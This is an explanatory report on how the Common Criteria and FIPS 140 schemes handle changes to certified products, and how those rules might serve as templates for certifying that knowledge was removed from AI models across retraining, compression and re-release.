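# Common Criteria assurance continuity and FIPS 140 revalidation as templates for AI model updates

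## What do a security certificate and a knowledge-removal certificate vouch for?

Governments use two schemes, Common Criteria and FIPS 140, to certify the security of information technology. Common Criteria, an international standard also published as ISO/IEC 15408, applies to almost any kind of product, from integrated circuits to operating systems. FIPS 140, a standard of the US and Canadian governments, applies only to cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data and manage keys. In both schemes an independent laboratory tests the product and a public authority decides whether to issue a certificate.

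That certificate covers one version of the product, set up in a particular way. Developers usually change the product before long, by fixing bugs, adding features or moving software onto new hardware. After each change, somebody has to decide whether the old certificate still applies, and the authorities behind both schemes have written detailed rules for this.

Developers of AI models may also come to need such rules. A developer can try to remove dangerous or private knowledge from a model, and an outside body could in principle certify that the removal worked. But developers also retrain, compress and re-release models, often within weeks. Common Criteria and FIPS 140 were not written for this case, so they apply only by analogy, and how far the analogy holds depends first on what each kind of certificate states.

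### Common Criteria: claims the developer writes down

A Common Criteria evaluation examines a target of evaluation, which Common Criteria (2022) defines as a set of software, firmware or hardware, possibly with its guidance documents. The target can be a whole product or only part of one, such as the cryptographic co-processor of a chip, or a database application without the client software that usually goes with it. Evaluators do not examine anything outside the target, and a developer may not present the evaluation of a part as an evaluation of the whole. Because some settings of a product such as an operating system would break its security requirements, the guidance for the evaluated version may permit only one configuration, or a few whose differences do not affect security.

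The developer states its claims in a document called the security target. This document lists the assets that need protection, the threats to them, and the developer's assumptions about the product's surroundings. It then sets security objectives and divides them between the product and its surroundings. The product's objectives become functional requirements, in standard wording from a catalogue, and separate assurance requirements specify what the evaluator will do to check them. Assurance here means grounds for confidence that a product meets its stated claims, which is different from the security itself.

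Evaluators test only the security objectives assigned to the product itself. If a security target assumes that the product will never be connected to an untrusted network, or that users will not write down their passwords, evaluators treat the assumption as true. The choice of threats is also a starting point outside the standard's scope, although according to the standard, the usefulness of the result depends heavily on how well the threats were chosen. A developer can write a security target from scratch or base it on a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for a type of product.

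Part 5 of Common Criteria (2022) defines seven evaluation levels, which determine how closely evaluators examine a product. At the lowest, EAL1, they test the product against a specification and search public sources for potential vulnerabilities, which they can do without the developer's help. At EAL4, the developer must provide the implementation of all the security functions, which for software means source code. Evaluators also look for weaknesses and try to exploit them in a vulnerability analysis. The product must resist attackers of "basic" potential at EAL2 and EAL3, "enhanced-basic" at EAL4 and "moderate" at EAL5. A higher level therefore means more scrutiny against a stronger attacker, but it does not add security functions to the product.

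The developer supplies the product and the evidence, a licensed laboratory evaluates them, and a national certification authority issues the certificate. The Common Criteria portal lists 18 countries that issue certificates and another 18 that accept them without issuing their own. Under Common Criteria's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), which governs changes to certified products, a certificate signifies that evaluators did all the work necessary to convince the authority that the target meets its assurance requirements. The evidence and results behind that decision form the assurance baseline. The document treats a patched version as a changed target, and also the same software on a new hardware platform. The next step depends on whether the change has a minor or major effect on assurance.

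These foundations look stable. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), the fifth edition of the standard's first part, appeared in May and has the same headings for the target of evaluation, its boundary and its configurations.

### FIPS 140: one list for everybody

FIPS 140 applies to a narrower object, the cryptographic module. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it in the glossary entry *cryptographic module* as the hardware, software or firmware that carries out approved cryptographic functions inside a boundary. AKIT's glossary entry *cryptographic boundary* reproduces the older FIPS 140-2 definition of that boundary as an explicitly defined, continuous perimeter around all the module's components.

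The current version, FIPS 140-3, takes its requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. As NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards* explains, these cover 11 areas, each with four levels of increasing strictness. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2024), a companion standard for testing turns each requirement into an assertion, a statement that must be true of the module at a given level. For each assertion, it lists the evidence that the vendor must supply and then the steps that the tester must carry out.

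The vendor hires an accredited laboratory to test the module and submit a report. The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security have run jointly since 1995, reviews the report, resolves any questions with the laboratory and adds the module to a public database. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, the programme has validated more than 5,000 modules, of which over 1,000 are active. A full validation normally stays on the active list for five years. US federal agencies must treat data behind unvalidated cryptography as unprotected plain text.

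Each database entry gives the validated version and, where it applies, the operational environment (the operating system and hardware on which the laboratory tested the module). NIST lets a vendor call its product "compliant" if the vendor believes it meets the standard, but reserves "validated" for modules that have passed laboratory testing and received a certificate number from the CMVP. A product that contains a validated module is not itself validated, and NIST gives no assurance that the product uses the module correctly.

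Buyers therefore need to read the two certificates differently. Two modules validated at the same FIPS 140-3 level were tested against the same assertions, at least where those assertions apply to both. But two firewalls with EAL4 certificates may have been evaluated against quite different security claims, and a buyer has to read the security targets to find out. Protection profiles narrow the gap, since products that follow the same profile share a core of requirements. FIPS 140's fixed list of assertions makes results easy to compare, but it is only possible because every FIPS 140 product does roughly the same job. Common Criteria can cover almost any product, but it lets the developer decide much of what is evaluated.

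### What a removal certificate could claim

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds specified knowledge. The idea grew out of privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, and researchers asked whether a company could comply without discarding a model also trained on thousands of other people's data. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) states the usual aim, which is for the model to behave as if it had never seen the data.

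Removing knowledge from a model is harder than deleting a row from a database. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can locate one training example among a model's parameters and cut it out. A developer can delete the example from the training data and train a new model, but this is expensive and, for the largest models, often infeasible. Cheaper methods adjust the existing parameters instead. The paper also distinguishes removal, which concerns what shaped the parameters, from suppression, which concerns what the model outputs. A filter that blocks answers about a toxin is suppression and leaves the model itself unchanged.

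A removal certificate, as used here, is a statement by an independent body that specified knowledge is absent from an identified model, to a stated standard of testing. Such certificates are best treated as hypothetical for now. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, note that Article 17 does not define how to test a trained model for traces of erased data, and they offer their own audit as empirical assurance, not as a formal guarantee. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) also proposes a way to give auditors evidence of removal. Both are research methods, far from a scheme with licensed laboratories and an authority that signs certificates. Without an official list of assertions to test against, a removal certificate would need its own document of claims, so it would resemble a Common Criteria certificate more than a FIPS 140 one. That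 document could include at least three different claims.

**The behaviour claim** is that the model does not reveal the knowledge when asked. An evaluator tests it with questions in many phrasings and languages. It is the easiest claim to check and the easiest to invalidate. Further training can invalidate it, and so can a change that leaves the weights as they were, such as a new system prompt or the loss of an output filter.

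**The recovery claim** is that the knowledge does not return when someone spends a stated amount of effort trying to restore it. A model can fail every question on a subject and still hold enough in its weights for a little extra training to restore the knowledge, so the certificate has to specify how many examples, how much computing power and which techniques the evaluator used. Common Criteria uses attack potentials to describe effort in a similar way. Any change to the weights puts the claim in doubt, because it may make the knowledge easier to recover than it was during the test. A better recovery technique can also defeat the claim, even if the model is unchanged.

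**The training-history claim** is that the developer never trained the model on the data, or that the model is equivalent to one that never was. Training the model on the excluded data voids the claim, as does merging in weights from another model trained on that data. Compressing the model does not change what it was trained on, though it may well change its answers.

None of these claims can substitute for another. Bogen and colleagues give the example of Spiderman. A developer could remove every copyrighted picture of the character from the training data and still have a model that draws something very like him, because models generalise from the rest of their training data. The claim about training history would then be true, but the claim about behaviour would be false. A person who wants personal data erased may care most about the training history. Someone worried about weapons will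 care more about whether the knowledge can be recovered, and little about which documents it came from.

Equivalence to a model that never saw the data is also difficult to measure. Gulati and Wunder fine-tuned two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on sets of 1,000 records, then repeated the fine-tuning from the same starting point without 200 of them. A common test of forgetting measures how well a score based on the model's prediction errors separates deleted records from records it never saw. The result ranges from 0 to 1, and people commonly read 0.5, which is no better than chance, as successful forgetting. The models from the repeat runs had never been fine-tuned on the deleted records, so their results should have been near 0.5, but across four pairings of model and dataset they were between 0.122 and 0.474.

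The comparison group was the most likely cause in the one pairing that was examined further. Replacing it with unseen records from the same pool as the deleted ones moved the result from 0.257 to 0.523. This check was made after the fact, so it cannot explain the other pairings, but it shows that a poor choice of comparison group can cause a model that is clean by construction to fail.

Gulati and Wunder then evaluated unlearning methods that take less computation than full retraining, using a pairing where the test had worked as expected. To pass, an unlearned model had to score near chance and lose no more than a tenth of its predictive quality, measured by perplexity. It also had to move at least half as far on the deleted records as full retraining did, while barely moving on the rest. They tried three methods, and no configuration passed. The experiment covers only small models and records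 added in fine-tuning. It cannot cover what the models learned in their original training, because outsiders have no clean copy to compare against. For that knowledge, the training-history claim would have to rest largely on the developer's own records.

### Identifying the model by its hash

Any certificate has to identify what it covers, and even the lowest Common Criteria level requires unique identification of the target. A cryptographic hash of a model's checkpoint can identify the model precisely. A checkpoint is one saved set of a model's weights, in practice one or more large files of numbers. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 64 characters for SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches. An issuer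 could print the hash on the certificate, and anyone with a copy of the weights could check whether it is the one the laboratory tested. A customer who reaches the model only through a hosted service has no file to check and must rely on the provider's statement that it is the tested model.

The hash shows only whether the weights file is identical to the one certified. Saving the same weights in a different file format changes the hash, although the model computes exactly what it did before. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision so that the model runs with fewer computing resources, also changes it, as does a month of training on the material that the developer had removed. The new hash doesn't reveal the size or kind of change. The system's behaviour can also change while the hash stays the same. A provider that switches off an output filter leaves the hash of the weights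 unchanged but may invalidate the certificate's claim about behaviour. An issuer could close part of this gap by listing the filter, the system prompt and other surrounding software on the certificate, much as a CMVP entry lists the operational environment.

FIPS 140 sorts changes into revalidation categories, and Common Criteria assumes that evaluators need not repeat all their earlier work each time a product changes. Both therefore need an account of what the developer changed and which parts of the original evidence the change affects, which a hash cannot supply. A stricter issuer could void the certificate after any hash mismatch. That rule would be simple and hard to cheat, but it would send a file converted to another format back to the laboratory just as it would a retrained model, and a developer who releases updates every few weeks would spend most of the year without a valid certificate.

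## When does Common Criteria call a change minor or major?

Countries accept one another's Common Criteria certificates under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA). A country that accepts a foreign certificate also relies on the foreign authority's decisions about later versions of the product, so the members have agreed on minimum rules for those decisions, published in *Assurance Continuity*. Version 2.2 (2021) sets out the full test for whether a change is minor or major, and the current version, 3.1 (February 2024), keeps the test but changes some of the examples.

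After a minor change, the authority extends the existing certificate to the new version through a maintenance addendum, a public note that lists the versions the certificate covers. After a major change, the existing certificate does not cover the new version. A laboratory has to re-evaluate the product, reusing earlier results that still hold. If the product passes, the authority issues a new certificate.

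### Effect on the product and effect on assurance

In version 2.2, Common Criteria defines a minor change as one with so little effect on assurance that evaluators need not repeat their work. A major change affects assurance enough that they must repeat it. The developer still has to test a minor change as part of its regression testing, which checks that a new release has not broken anything that used to work. A change to the development environment (the tools, sites and procedures the developer uses to build and deliver the product) is minor if the developer can show that it does not affect the other assurance measures.

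The document then separates a change's effect on the product from its effect on assurance in the product. A change to many parts of the product, or to one very small part, may have far-reaching effects on assurance or none. The number of changed files or lines is therefore a poor guide to whether a change is minor or major. For example, renaming a product is a minor change even though it can alter every screen and every page of the manual, while adding a few lines to the code that checks a smart card's PIN is a major one.

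This is because the certificate is based on the specification, design and test results that evaluators examined. If those still describe the new version, the evaluators' conclusion still applies. If they don't, the new version may be as secure as the old one, or more so, but no independent party has grounds for saying so.

It also means the same edit can count differently for two products. At EAL1, the lowest evaluation level, evaluators do not examine source code, and version 2.2 lists a source code change to an EAL1 product as an example of a minor change. At EAL4 the source code is part of the evidence, so the same edit needs a closer look. The 2012 version of the Common Criteria document has a similar rule for changes that are "invisible" at the most detailed level of design the evaluators saw. For these, the developer only has to show how it tested the change and explain why that was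 enough. The less closely evaluators looked, the more a developer can change without affecting their findings. This is consistent, since a shallow evaluation gave little assurance to lose, but it means a buyer can learn very little from a long run of minor changes to an EAL1 product.

According to the Common Criteria document on assurance continuity, there is "no fixed method" for telling major changes from minor ones, because nobody can predict every possible change to every possible product. A bug fix can be either, since neither its extent nor its effect on assurance is predictable. The document states an assumption that some means exists of keeping national authorities consistent in how they classify changes, and much depends on this assumption because there is no fixed method.

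Attack methods that have appeared since certification don't affect whether a change is classed as minor or major. A change can be minor even if attackers have since learned to break the product. New attacks are handled by a separate procedure called re-assessment.

### The typical cases

In place of a method, version 2.2 has lists of typical changes. The minor ones are:

- **Changes to the product's surroundings that leave the target of evaluation alone.** A developer may move certified software to new hardware, for instance, where the hardware is not part of the target. This is likely to be minor if the interface between them stays the same and major if it changes.
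- **Changes to the target that do not affect the assurance evidence**, such as the source code edit at EAL1.
- **Editorial changes to the evidence**, such as corrected grammar or a clearer sentence in a specification. There is an exception for protection profiles that demand exact compliance, where even an editorial change to the security objectives is major.
- **Changes to the development environment with no knock-on effect.** The example is a developer that replaces its configuration management tool, the system that keeps track of the versions of a product's parts, and gives convincing reasons why nothing else is affected.
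- **Changes to the opening parts of the security target**, such as the product's name. New wording for the threats, assumptions or objectives is also likely to be minor, as long as the security requirements stay the same.

Under the last item, a developer may be able to rewrite the threats and assumptions in a security target without a new evaluation, even though they are the part a buyer can most easily understand. This is probably because evaluators test the product against the requirements, so their results still hold if the requirements don't change.

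The list of typical major changes has only three kinds. The developer may add or delete assurance requirements, which changes how closely evaluators should have examined the target. It may change the functional requirements, which probably moves the target's boundary. Or it may make a set of minor changes that together have a major effect on security.

Changes to requirements alter what the developer claims. Adding an assurance requirement to the certificate, for example, is a major change even if the software stays the same. But neither list covers what is probably the most common hard case, in which the developer rewrites the code behind a claim without changing the claim. The authority then has to return to the definition and decide whether the evaluators' work still holds. Guidance for particular products can help, as it does for smart cards.

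### Small changes that add up

Several minor changes can together be major. Suppose one update lets a device accept longer messages from the network. The component that receives them handles the extra length safely, so the change is minor. A later update passes those messages to an older component. This update also looks harmless on its own, because it only connects two working parts, but evaluators tested the older component only with short messages, so the two updates together create a weakness.

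An authority that compared each version only with the one before it could miss this. Version 2.2 therefore has the developer describe changes relative to the assurance baseline from the original evaluation. If a product has gone through five minor updates, the authority has to judge the fifth version against the one that the laboratory evaluated. The baseline changes only when a re-evaluation produces a new certificate.

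The document gives no rule for adding up changes, such as a maximum number of updates or a scale for scoring them, so the authority has to judge the total as it judges a single change. It may also consider other factors, such as the time since certification. A product whose changes are all minor can therefore still need re-evaluation.

### What has changed since 2004

The first version of the Common Criteria document, from February 2004, already had the distinction between product and assurance, the statement that there is no fixed method, and the warnings about bug fixes and accumulated changes. Later versions mostly changed the examples and procedures.

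Two of the 2004 examples have since been removed. In the first, a change to source code comments, which have no effect on the running program, was typically minor, while a change to compiler instructions was likely to be major, particularly if the certificate included claims about the developer's tools. The compiler translates source code into the program that runs, so new instructions can produce a different program from the same source. In the second, using procedures that evaluators had not assessed, such as a new way of delivering the product, was a major change. The 2004 document set no time limit on maintenance as long as the certificate was valid.

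Version 2.1, published in June 2012, no longer included either example. When a change to the development environment affected some assurance measures, a laboratory could now evaluate only those measures, in what is called a subset evaluation, and the change could still count as minor. Maintenance could generally continue for two years after certification, though each national scheme could lengthen or shorten that period. Version 2.2 added re-assessment in 2021 but did not change the definitions of minor and major.

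The members then revised the document twice in a year, producing version 3.0 and then version 3.1, dated 29 February 2024. The Japanese translations are CCRA's *保証継続* (2023) and *保証継続* (2024), respectively. Version 3.1 is current, according to Common Criteria's official document list, *Publications*. According to the version history in the 2024 translation, version 3.0 extended maintenance until the original certificate expires, and version 3.1 extended it to cover added flaw remediation, meaning a developer's procedures for receiving reports of flaws and correcting them.

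A developer can now add flaw remediation to an existing certificate, or move to a stricter form of it, as a minor change. Under version 2.2 this would have been a major change, because it adds an assurance requirement. A laboratory still has to check the new procedures in a subset evaluation, and the procedures must not affect the product or its design information. The exception seems sensible, since developers previously needed a re-evaluation to get credit for handling flaws better.

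Version 3.1 is stricter about development and production environments, and now lists changes that may affect their confidentiality or integrity as typical major changes. An intruder there could steal secret design information or tamper with the product before it ships. Updated site procedures and security measures can still count as minor after a subset evaluation, so the authority has to decide which updates put confidentiality or integrity in doubt.

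A new passage also covers accumulated changes. In the Japanese text, a series of maintenance rounds for minor changes counts as a major change because the security effects compound, and the combination then needs re-evaluation. The more plausible reading is that this applies only when the minor changes together have a major effect. The passage refers back to the older example, which is limited to that case, and a literal reading would make almost any second or third update major, so developers could hardly use the extended maintenance period. The longer period does give small changes more time to accumulate, which may be why CCRA members wanted the warning repeated.

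### The EU's legal definitions

European Union law defines minor and major changes for the EUCC, the EU's certification scheme based on Common Criteria. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), which amends the scheme's rules, was adopted on 8 December 2025 and entered into force at the end of that month. It defines a minor change as any change in the certified target or its environment that "does not adversely impact the assurance expressed in the EUCC certificate", and a major change as any change that "may adversely impact" that assurance.

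The Commission's two definitions seem to overlap, because a minor change is one that "does not" do harm and a major change is one that "may". This makes no difference when the effect of a change is known. But if a change is in fact harmless and nobody has established that, it seems to meet both definitions, because it does no harm but, for all anyone knows, it may. The definitions include no rule for which should prevail.

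One way to reconcile the definitions is to read "assurance" as grounds for confidence. A product can lose assurance in this sense without becoming less secure. If a developer replaces part of a security function and nobody knows whether the new part resists attack as well as the old one did, there are weaker grounds for confidence than before. The change has then adversely affected assurance, whatever a later test finds, so it is major and not also minor. On this reading, a change whose effect is unknown is major.

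The rest of the regulation supports the same conclusion. No new certificate is needed where the certification body has "confirmed" that the changes are minor, and it is hard to confirm that a change is harmless without examining it. The European Commission adds in the recitals, the explanatory passages before the binding articles, that any change that may adversely affect assurance should require re-evaluation.

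The recognition arrangement, which the Commission took into account when drafting its definitions, is more explicit about the burden of proof than the EU regulation. Under version 2.2 of the Common Criteria document, it "must be demonstrated" that the changes do not harm the assurance baseline before a product qualifies for maintenance. Re-evaluation is for cases where the developer "could not (or chooses not to)" demonstrate this. The developer therefore has to make the case for maintenance, which it does in an impact analysis report. An authority can refuse maintenance if it finds that case unconvincing, even if it has found no flaw in the new version. Under the EU regulation, a certification body that has to confirm that a change is minor will also need the developer to supply the reasons.

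A weakness of this reading is that "may" has no lower limit. Almost any edit to a program may conceivably introduce a flaw, so a certification body that took the word literally would classify few changes as minor. In practice it has to ask whether there is a reasonable doubt, and the regulation does not define how much doubt is reasonable. The recitals also describe minor changes more loosely, as "often characterised by their limited effect" on the product's assurance statement. A limited effect could still be slightly harmful, which the binding definition would not allow. The recognition arrangement is also looser, accepting changes with "little or no" effect on assurance, because its test is whether evaluators need to repeat their work. A change that does slight but measurable harm to assurance could therefore be minor under the arrangement and major under the wording of the EU regulation.

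Most of the Commission's examples follow version 3.1 of the arrangement's document. Editorial changes are minor, and so are changes to the target's environment that don't change the target itself. Several minor changes may together be major if their combined effect on security is significant. A bug fix may also be major if it compromises the assurance that the certificate provides.

But the Commission also lists as major any change that a developer makes to the target "to resolve an exploitable vulnerability", which is not on the arrangement's own list. The regulation gives no reason for this, but the difference between security and assurance probably explains it. The repair probably makes the product more secure, but the old evaluation is no longer grounds for confidence in its security. An exploitable vulnerability shows that something was wrong with the product or that the original evaluation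 missed something, and the repair usually changes security-relevant code that only the developer has tested.

Under this rule, when someone discovers a serious weakness, customers may have to choose between a certified version that attackers can exploit and a repaired version that has no certificate yet. The EUCC has separate patch procedures for this problem.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published its *Guidelines on assurance continuity* (2025) two days after the Commission adopted the regulation. The guidelines give practical scenarios for telling minor changes from major ones. The scenarios deal mainly with vulnerability assessment, and ENISA developed them with a group of national experts on EUCC maintenance, according to its page about the scheme. European smart card certifiers had been using similar scenarios since 2017.

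### The smart card cases

A smart card is a small single-chip computer that stores secrets such as payment keys. An attacker may have the card in hand, which allows physical attacks that are impossible against a distant server. In a side-channel attack, the attacker measures the chip's power use or timing and infers the secret from those measurements. In a fault injection attack, the attacker disturbs the chip, for example with a laser or a sudden change in voltage, and tries to make it skip a security check. Evaluators run both kinds of attack in the laboratory, so their results depend on how the physical chip behaves as well as on its design.

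A November 2017 volume of the Joint Interpretation Library, a series of guidance documents, explains how the Common Criteria rules apply to changes in smart cards and similar devices. It covers only vulnerability assessment and gives a verdict for each case, along with the tests that should follow. An April 2024 reissue, adapted to the 2022 edition of Common Criteria, has the same cases and verdicts.

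One example is the random number generator, which the chip needs to create keys that nobody can guess. If the manufacturer changes only the generator's interfaces, through which other parts of the chip collect the numbers, the change can be minor, and the laboratory runs no penetration tests. If it changes the entropy source, the analogue circuit whose physical noise makes the numbers unpredictable, the change is major. The laboratory then has to test the quality of the numbers statistically and should also consider physical attacks. Both edits may be small, and both are in the same block of the chip, but the claim of unpredictability depends on the entropy source.

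In another case, the manufacturer makes a small addition to the design, such as one more communication interface, and then runs a full re-synthesis. Synthesis software turns the designers' code-like description of the chip into a network of logic gates, and other software decides where to place the gates and how to wire them together. Running the whole process again can move all the gates and wires. The chip's functions may stay the same, but signals take different times to arrive and the circuit reacts differently to a laser. The guidance therefore treats the result as a physically completely new chip and the change as major, however small the edit, and the laboratory has to repeat its full testing.

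A partial re-synthesis is a major change by default, but the classification depends on how much of the chip it affects and which other modules are involved. The manufacturer must give reviewers enough detail to compare the old and new designs at the lowest level, down to single transistors if necessary.

Moving an application or a cryptographic library from one type of memory to another, such as from read-only to rewritable memory, is also a major change, even if the source code is identical. If the code only moves to a different address within the same memory, the change can be minor. The likely reason is that different types of memory have different electrical behaviour, so an attacker who measures or disturbs the chip may get different results. Even so, a minimum set of checks may be enough for a move between memory types, and a laboratory that has seen several similar moves on similar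 products may be able to skip them.

Moving production to another factory is also typically a major change, even when the design files stay the same. The laboratory has to check that the new chips leak no more information through their power use than the old ones, and that the protections against fault injection still behave the same way. If the manufacturer also moves to a process with smaller transistors, the laboratory has to repeat its full testing, because the smaller chip always differs in what it leaks, how its entropy source behaves and how well it tolerates faults.

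Changes to functions unrelated to security can be minor. Examples include new return codes, a fix for a functional bug, or a non-payment application added to a payment card. These changes need no penetration tests as long as the impact analysis finds no side effects. Side effects are possible because even an unrelated function runs on the same chip that stores the secrets.

The remaining cases follow similar reasoning:

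| Change | Verdict | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| New text for a mandatory security recommendation in the user guidance | Major | Other functional changes to the guidance are minor |
| Small wiring fix in interfaces or memory logic | Minor | These parts do not handle sensitive data |
| Small wiring fix in the voltage regulator | Major | The chip may leak more, or react differently to disturbed voltage |
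| Different memory size, with only local changes to the layout | Minor | Tests are still necessary if neighbouring modules change enough to affect leakage or fault resistance |
| New code in a start-up loader that the manufacturer permanently blocks before delivery | Minor | The loader runs only in secure premises |
| New cryptographic calculation in a start-up loader without adequate protection | Major | It may open the way to physical attacks |
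| Longer RSA keys in the cryptographic library | Major | The random masking that hides the key may work less well |
| Almost the same software on another chip from the same family | Usually major | Experience with similar products may make tests unnecessary |

The cases suggest that rebuilding or moving a product can be a major change even when its design stays the same, a point that is easy to miss in the general definitions. The design files may be identical after a move to another factory, but the evaluators attacked chips from the old factory, and the new one makes different chips. The 2004 example of compiler instructions applied the same idea to software, because changing those instructions leaves the source code the same but may change the program built from it. That example no longer appears, but under version 3.1 a developer still has to consider whether a change has affected its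 development tools or manufacturing process. The idea is also relevant to AI models, which developers often convert or compress without further training.

The rule has limits, since a different memory size can force the manufacturer to redo part of the layout and still count as a minor change if the effects stay local. The general document also treats a move to new hardware as probably minor when the hardware lies outside the target and the interface stays the same, whereas moving almost the same smart card software to a sister chip is usually a major change. These verdicts are compatible because the evaluations cover different things. The computer that runs a database program, for example, may lie outside the target, in which case the evaluation makes no claim about it. A smart card evaluation tests the software and the chip together, and some of its most important results, such as how much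 the card reveals through its power use, are true only of that combination.

Major changes can also require very different amounts of work. The laboratory may have to repeat everything after a full re-synthesis, compare a few measurements after a change of factory, or do no penetration testing after a type of memory change it has seen many times. An independent evaluator has to decide how much testing is enough for a major change, whereas the developer's own tests normally suffice for a minor one.

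## Who checks a developer's claim that a change is minor?

The developer first judges for itself whether the change is minor, then sends an impact analysis report to the national authority that issued the certificate. The authority can disagree, but it works mainly from the developer's account, and no laboratory has to test the changed product. A laboratory takes part only if the developer has also changed how it builds or delivers the product, and the laboratory then checks only those procedures.

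### The developer's analysis

Version 2.2 of the Common Criteria document on assurance continuity divides the analysis into five steps. The developer first identifies the certified version and its assurance baseline. It then describes every change to the product and the development environment in enough detail to show what was done, though not necessarily how.

The third step is probably the hardest. The developer goes through the assurance requirements one by one and checks whether each change affects the evidence it supplied for them. The document has nine questions about changes to the product, such as whether the change affects the security target, the design, the user guidance, the tests or the vulnerability analysis. Another nine cover the development environment, including delivery procedures, site security, programming tools and manufacturing. Some answers are easy. A new graphical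 interface delivered the same way as the old one does not affect the delivery evidence, but it may well affect the design description.

In the fourth step, the developer works out how to revise the affected documents, which may require regression tests. It can, for example, repeat a sample of the tests it gave the evaluators for the original certificate. If it writes new tests, it must report their purpose but need not include the test scripts. Finally, it concludes whether the overall effect on assurance is minor or major.

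*Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance* (2023), from Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), uses invented products to show the reasoning that the agency's scheme expects. In one example, a program waits about ten seconds before it shows an error message when a client loses its connection, and the developer shortens the wait to three seconds. The change isn't obviously minor, because the code is part of an authentication function and the change affects both the specification and the administrator's guide.

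The developer in the example argues that the change is minor because nothing depends on the missing seven seconds. Other parts of the program call the code as before and get the same error number back. The code does not interact with users or other modules while it runs, and no other process relies on its timing. Administrators have no security task to do during the wait, and the message gives them the same information as before. A reviewer could ask for proof of each of these claims about the program.

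IPA also requires the developer to examine the product in more detail than the evaluators did. A change to one module's source code may alter the error code of a security function that the module calls only indirectly, and a small edit to a start-up script may disrupt the timing that other functions depend on. If the product was certified at a low level, the documents the developer gave the evaluators aren't detailed enough to show such effects. The requirement partly makes up for the general rules' leniency towards products that had a shallow evaluation, but the developer still does this analysis itself.

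The finished report must have six parts:

- an introduction that identifies the report, the developer, the changed version and the certified version, along with the certified version's security target and the reports from its evaluation
- a description of the changes to the product and the development environment
- a list of the evidence that each change affects
- a brief description of how the developer revised that evidence
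- a conclusion on whether each change, and all of them together, is minor or major
- an annex with the titles and version numbers of the updated documents.

Under version 2.2, the developer "shall" report its verdict on each change but only "should" give its reasons. An authority can still insist on the reasons, because it must be satisfied with the report before accepting the change. IPA warns developers that it may ask for more evidence if a report relies on subjective claims, such as a statement that a change "is thought not to have an impact".

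### The authority and the laboratory

The authority reads the analysis alongside the original certificate, the security target and the laboratory's evaluation report. It usually discusses the analysis with the developer until it considers the analysis complete and consistent. It then tells the developer its decision and records its reasons, which a committee of the recognition arrangement may use to compare how different countries classify changes. A developer can apply only to the authority that certified the original product, so it can't take a doubtful change to a more lenient country.

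National authorities add their own detail to the general rules. IPA has a 24-item checklist that a developer should go through before applying. At any evaluation level, a new external interface for a security function or an unexpected regression test result points to re-evaluation. At EAL4, so does a change to the source code behind a security function. The developer can sometimes argue that an item doesn't call for re-evaluation, but it must then include the argument in its report.

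Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes much shorter explanations, at least in the summaries of its reports. For one product certified in 2025, BSI describes a change to the implementation, meaning the source code or hardware design, and concludes from "the nature of the change" that it is minor. A reader of the summary cannot tell how BSI would rule on a similar change to another product. BSI is not necessarily more lenient than IPA, though, since the two may have considered quite different changes.

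When development procedures have changed, a laboratory carries out a subset evaluation of the affected assurance requirements and gives the authority a partial report. According to CCRA, under version 3.1 this route also covers repeat audits of development sites when an earlier audit expires. The product may be unchanged, as in one German case where BSI extended a certificate after an update that concerned only the security of the product's life cycle.

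A laboratory may examine new entry controls at the developer's office while nobody outside the company tests the new code in the product. This is because a product change that needs an evaluator's attention is by definition major and leads to re-evaluation, whereas a change to development procedures can remain minor even though a laboratory has to examine it. The weak point is the first classification, because if the developer wrongly calls a product change minor and the authority agrees, no laboratory examines the change.

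### What the authority publishes

After accepting a minor change, the authority adds the maintenance addendum to the product's entry in its list of certified products. The addendum refers readers to the right security target and maintenance report for each version.

The maintenance report is a public extract from the impact analysis report. It should contain the introduction, the description of the changes and the list of affected evidence, although the authority may remove or paraphrase proprietary technical details. Version 3.1 also requires a summary of any subset evaluation. The full analysis is shared only between the developer and the authority. The extract need not include the conclusions, so an authority can tell the public what changed without explaining why the change was minor. Some authorities publish the reasons anyway, as the US scheme does in the reports described below.

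If the authority decides the change is major, the laboratory that re-evaluates the product can use the impact analysis to identify the parts that have not changed. A developer that expects this decision can go straight to re-evaluation without writing an impact analysis report.

### How long maintenance can continue

The general two-year limit in version 2.2 no longer applies, so a developer can apply for maintenance until the original certificate expires. Certificates are valid for five years by default, according to the Common Criteria Development Board's policy *Certificate Validity* (2021). Maintenance does not change the expiry date. Japan stops accepting applications three months before that date.

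The two-year figure still appears in a transition rule. For products evaluated under the previous edition of the standard, Common Criteria allows developers to start maintenance, re-evaluation or re-assessment only within two years of the initial certification. That edition is numbered 3.1, as is the current document on assurance continuity. National practice may also lag, since a US maintenance report from December 2025 still cites the 2012 continuity document.

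A longer period allows more rounds of maintenance, so it matters which version the authority uses for comparison. IPA's *JISEC-Assurance Continuity* requires developers to compare the new version with both the last maintained version and the originally certified one each time they repeat maintenance. The impact analysis report must describe every change since the initial certification, including those the authority has already accepted.

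The first comparison shows what is new in the latest release, where a reviewer would look for a new mistake. The second can reveal drift that is too gradual to see in any single release.

Other countries' published reports are less explicit about this. When BSI maintained the certificate for a German document-reading product a second time, it used the original certification documents, as updated in the first round, as its baseline. BSI could have made both of Japan's comparisons or only the more recent one.

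### CertAgent: a published maintenance report

The US scheme, the Common Criteria Evaluation and Validation Scheme (CCEVS), publishes fairly detailed reports. A good example is its *Assurance Continuity Maintenance Report for Information Security Corporation CertAgent/Dhuma v8.0*, dated 17 December 2025. CertAgent is software for running a certificate authority, which issues the digital certificates that computers use to identify websites, people and devices. CertAgent has more than 1,000 deployments. The report covers the product's third round of maintenance, which moved it from patch level 0.4 to 0.6.

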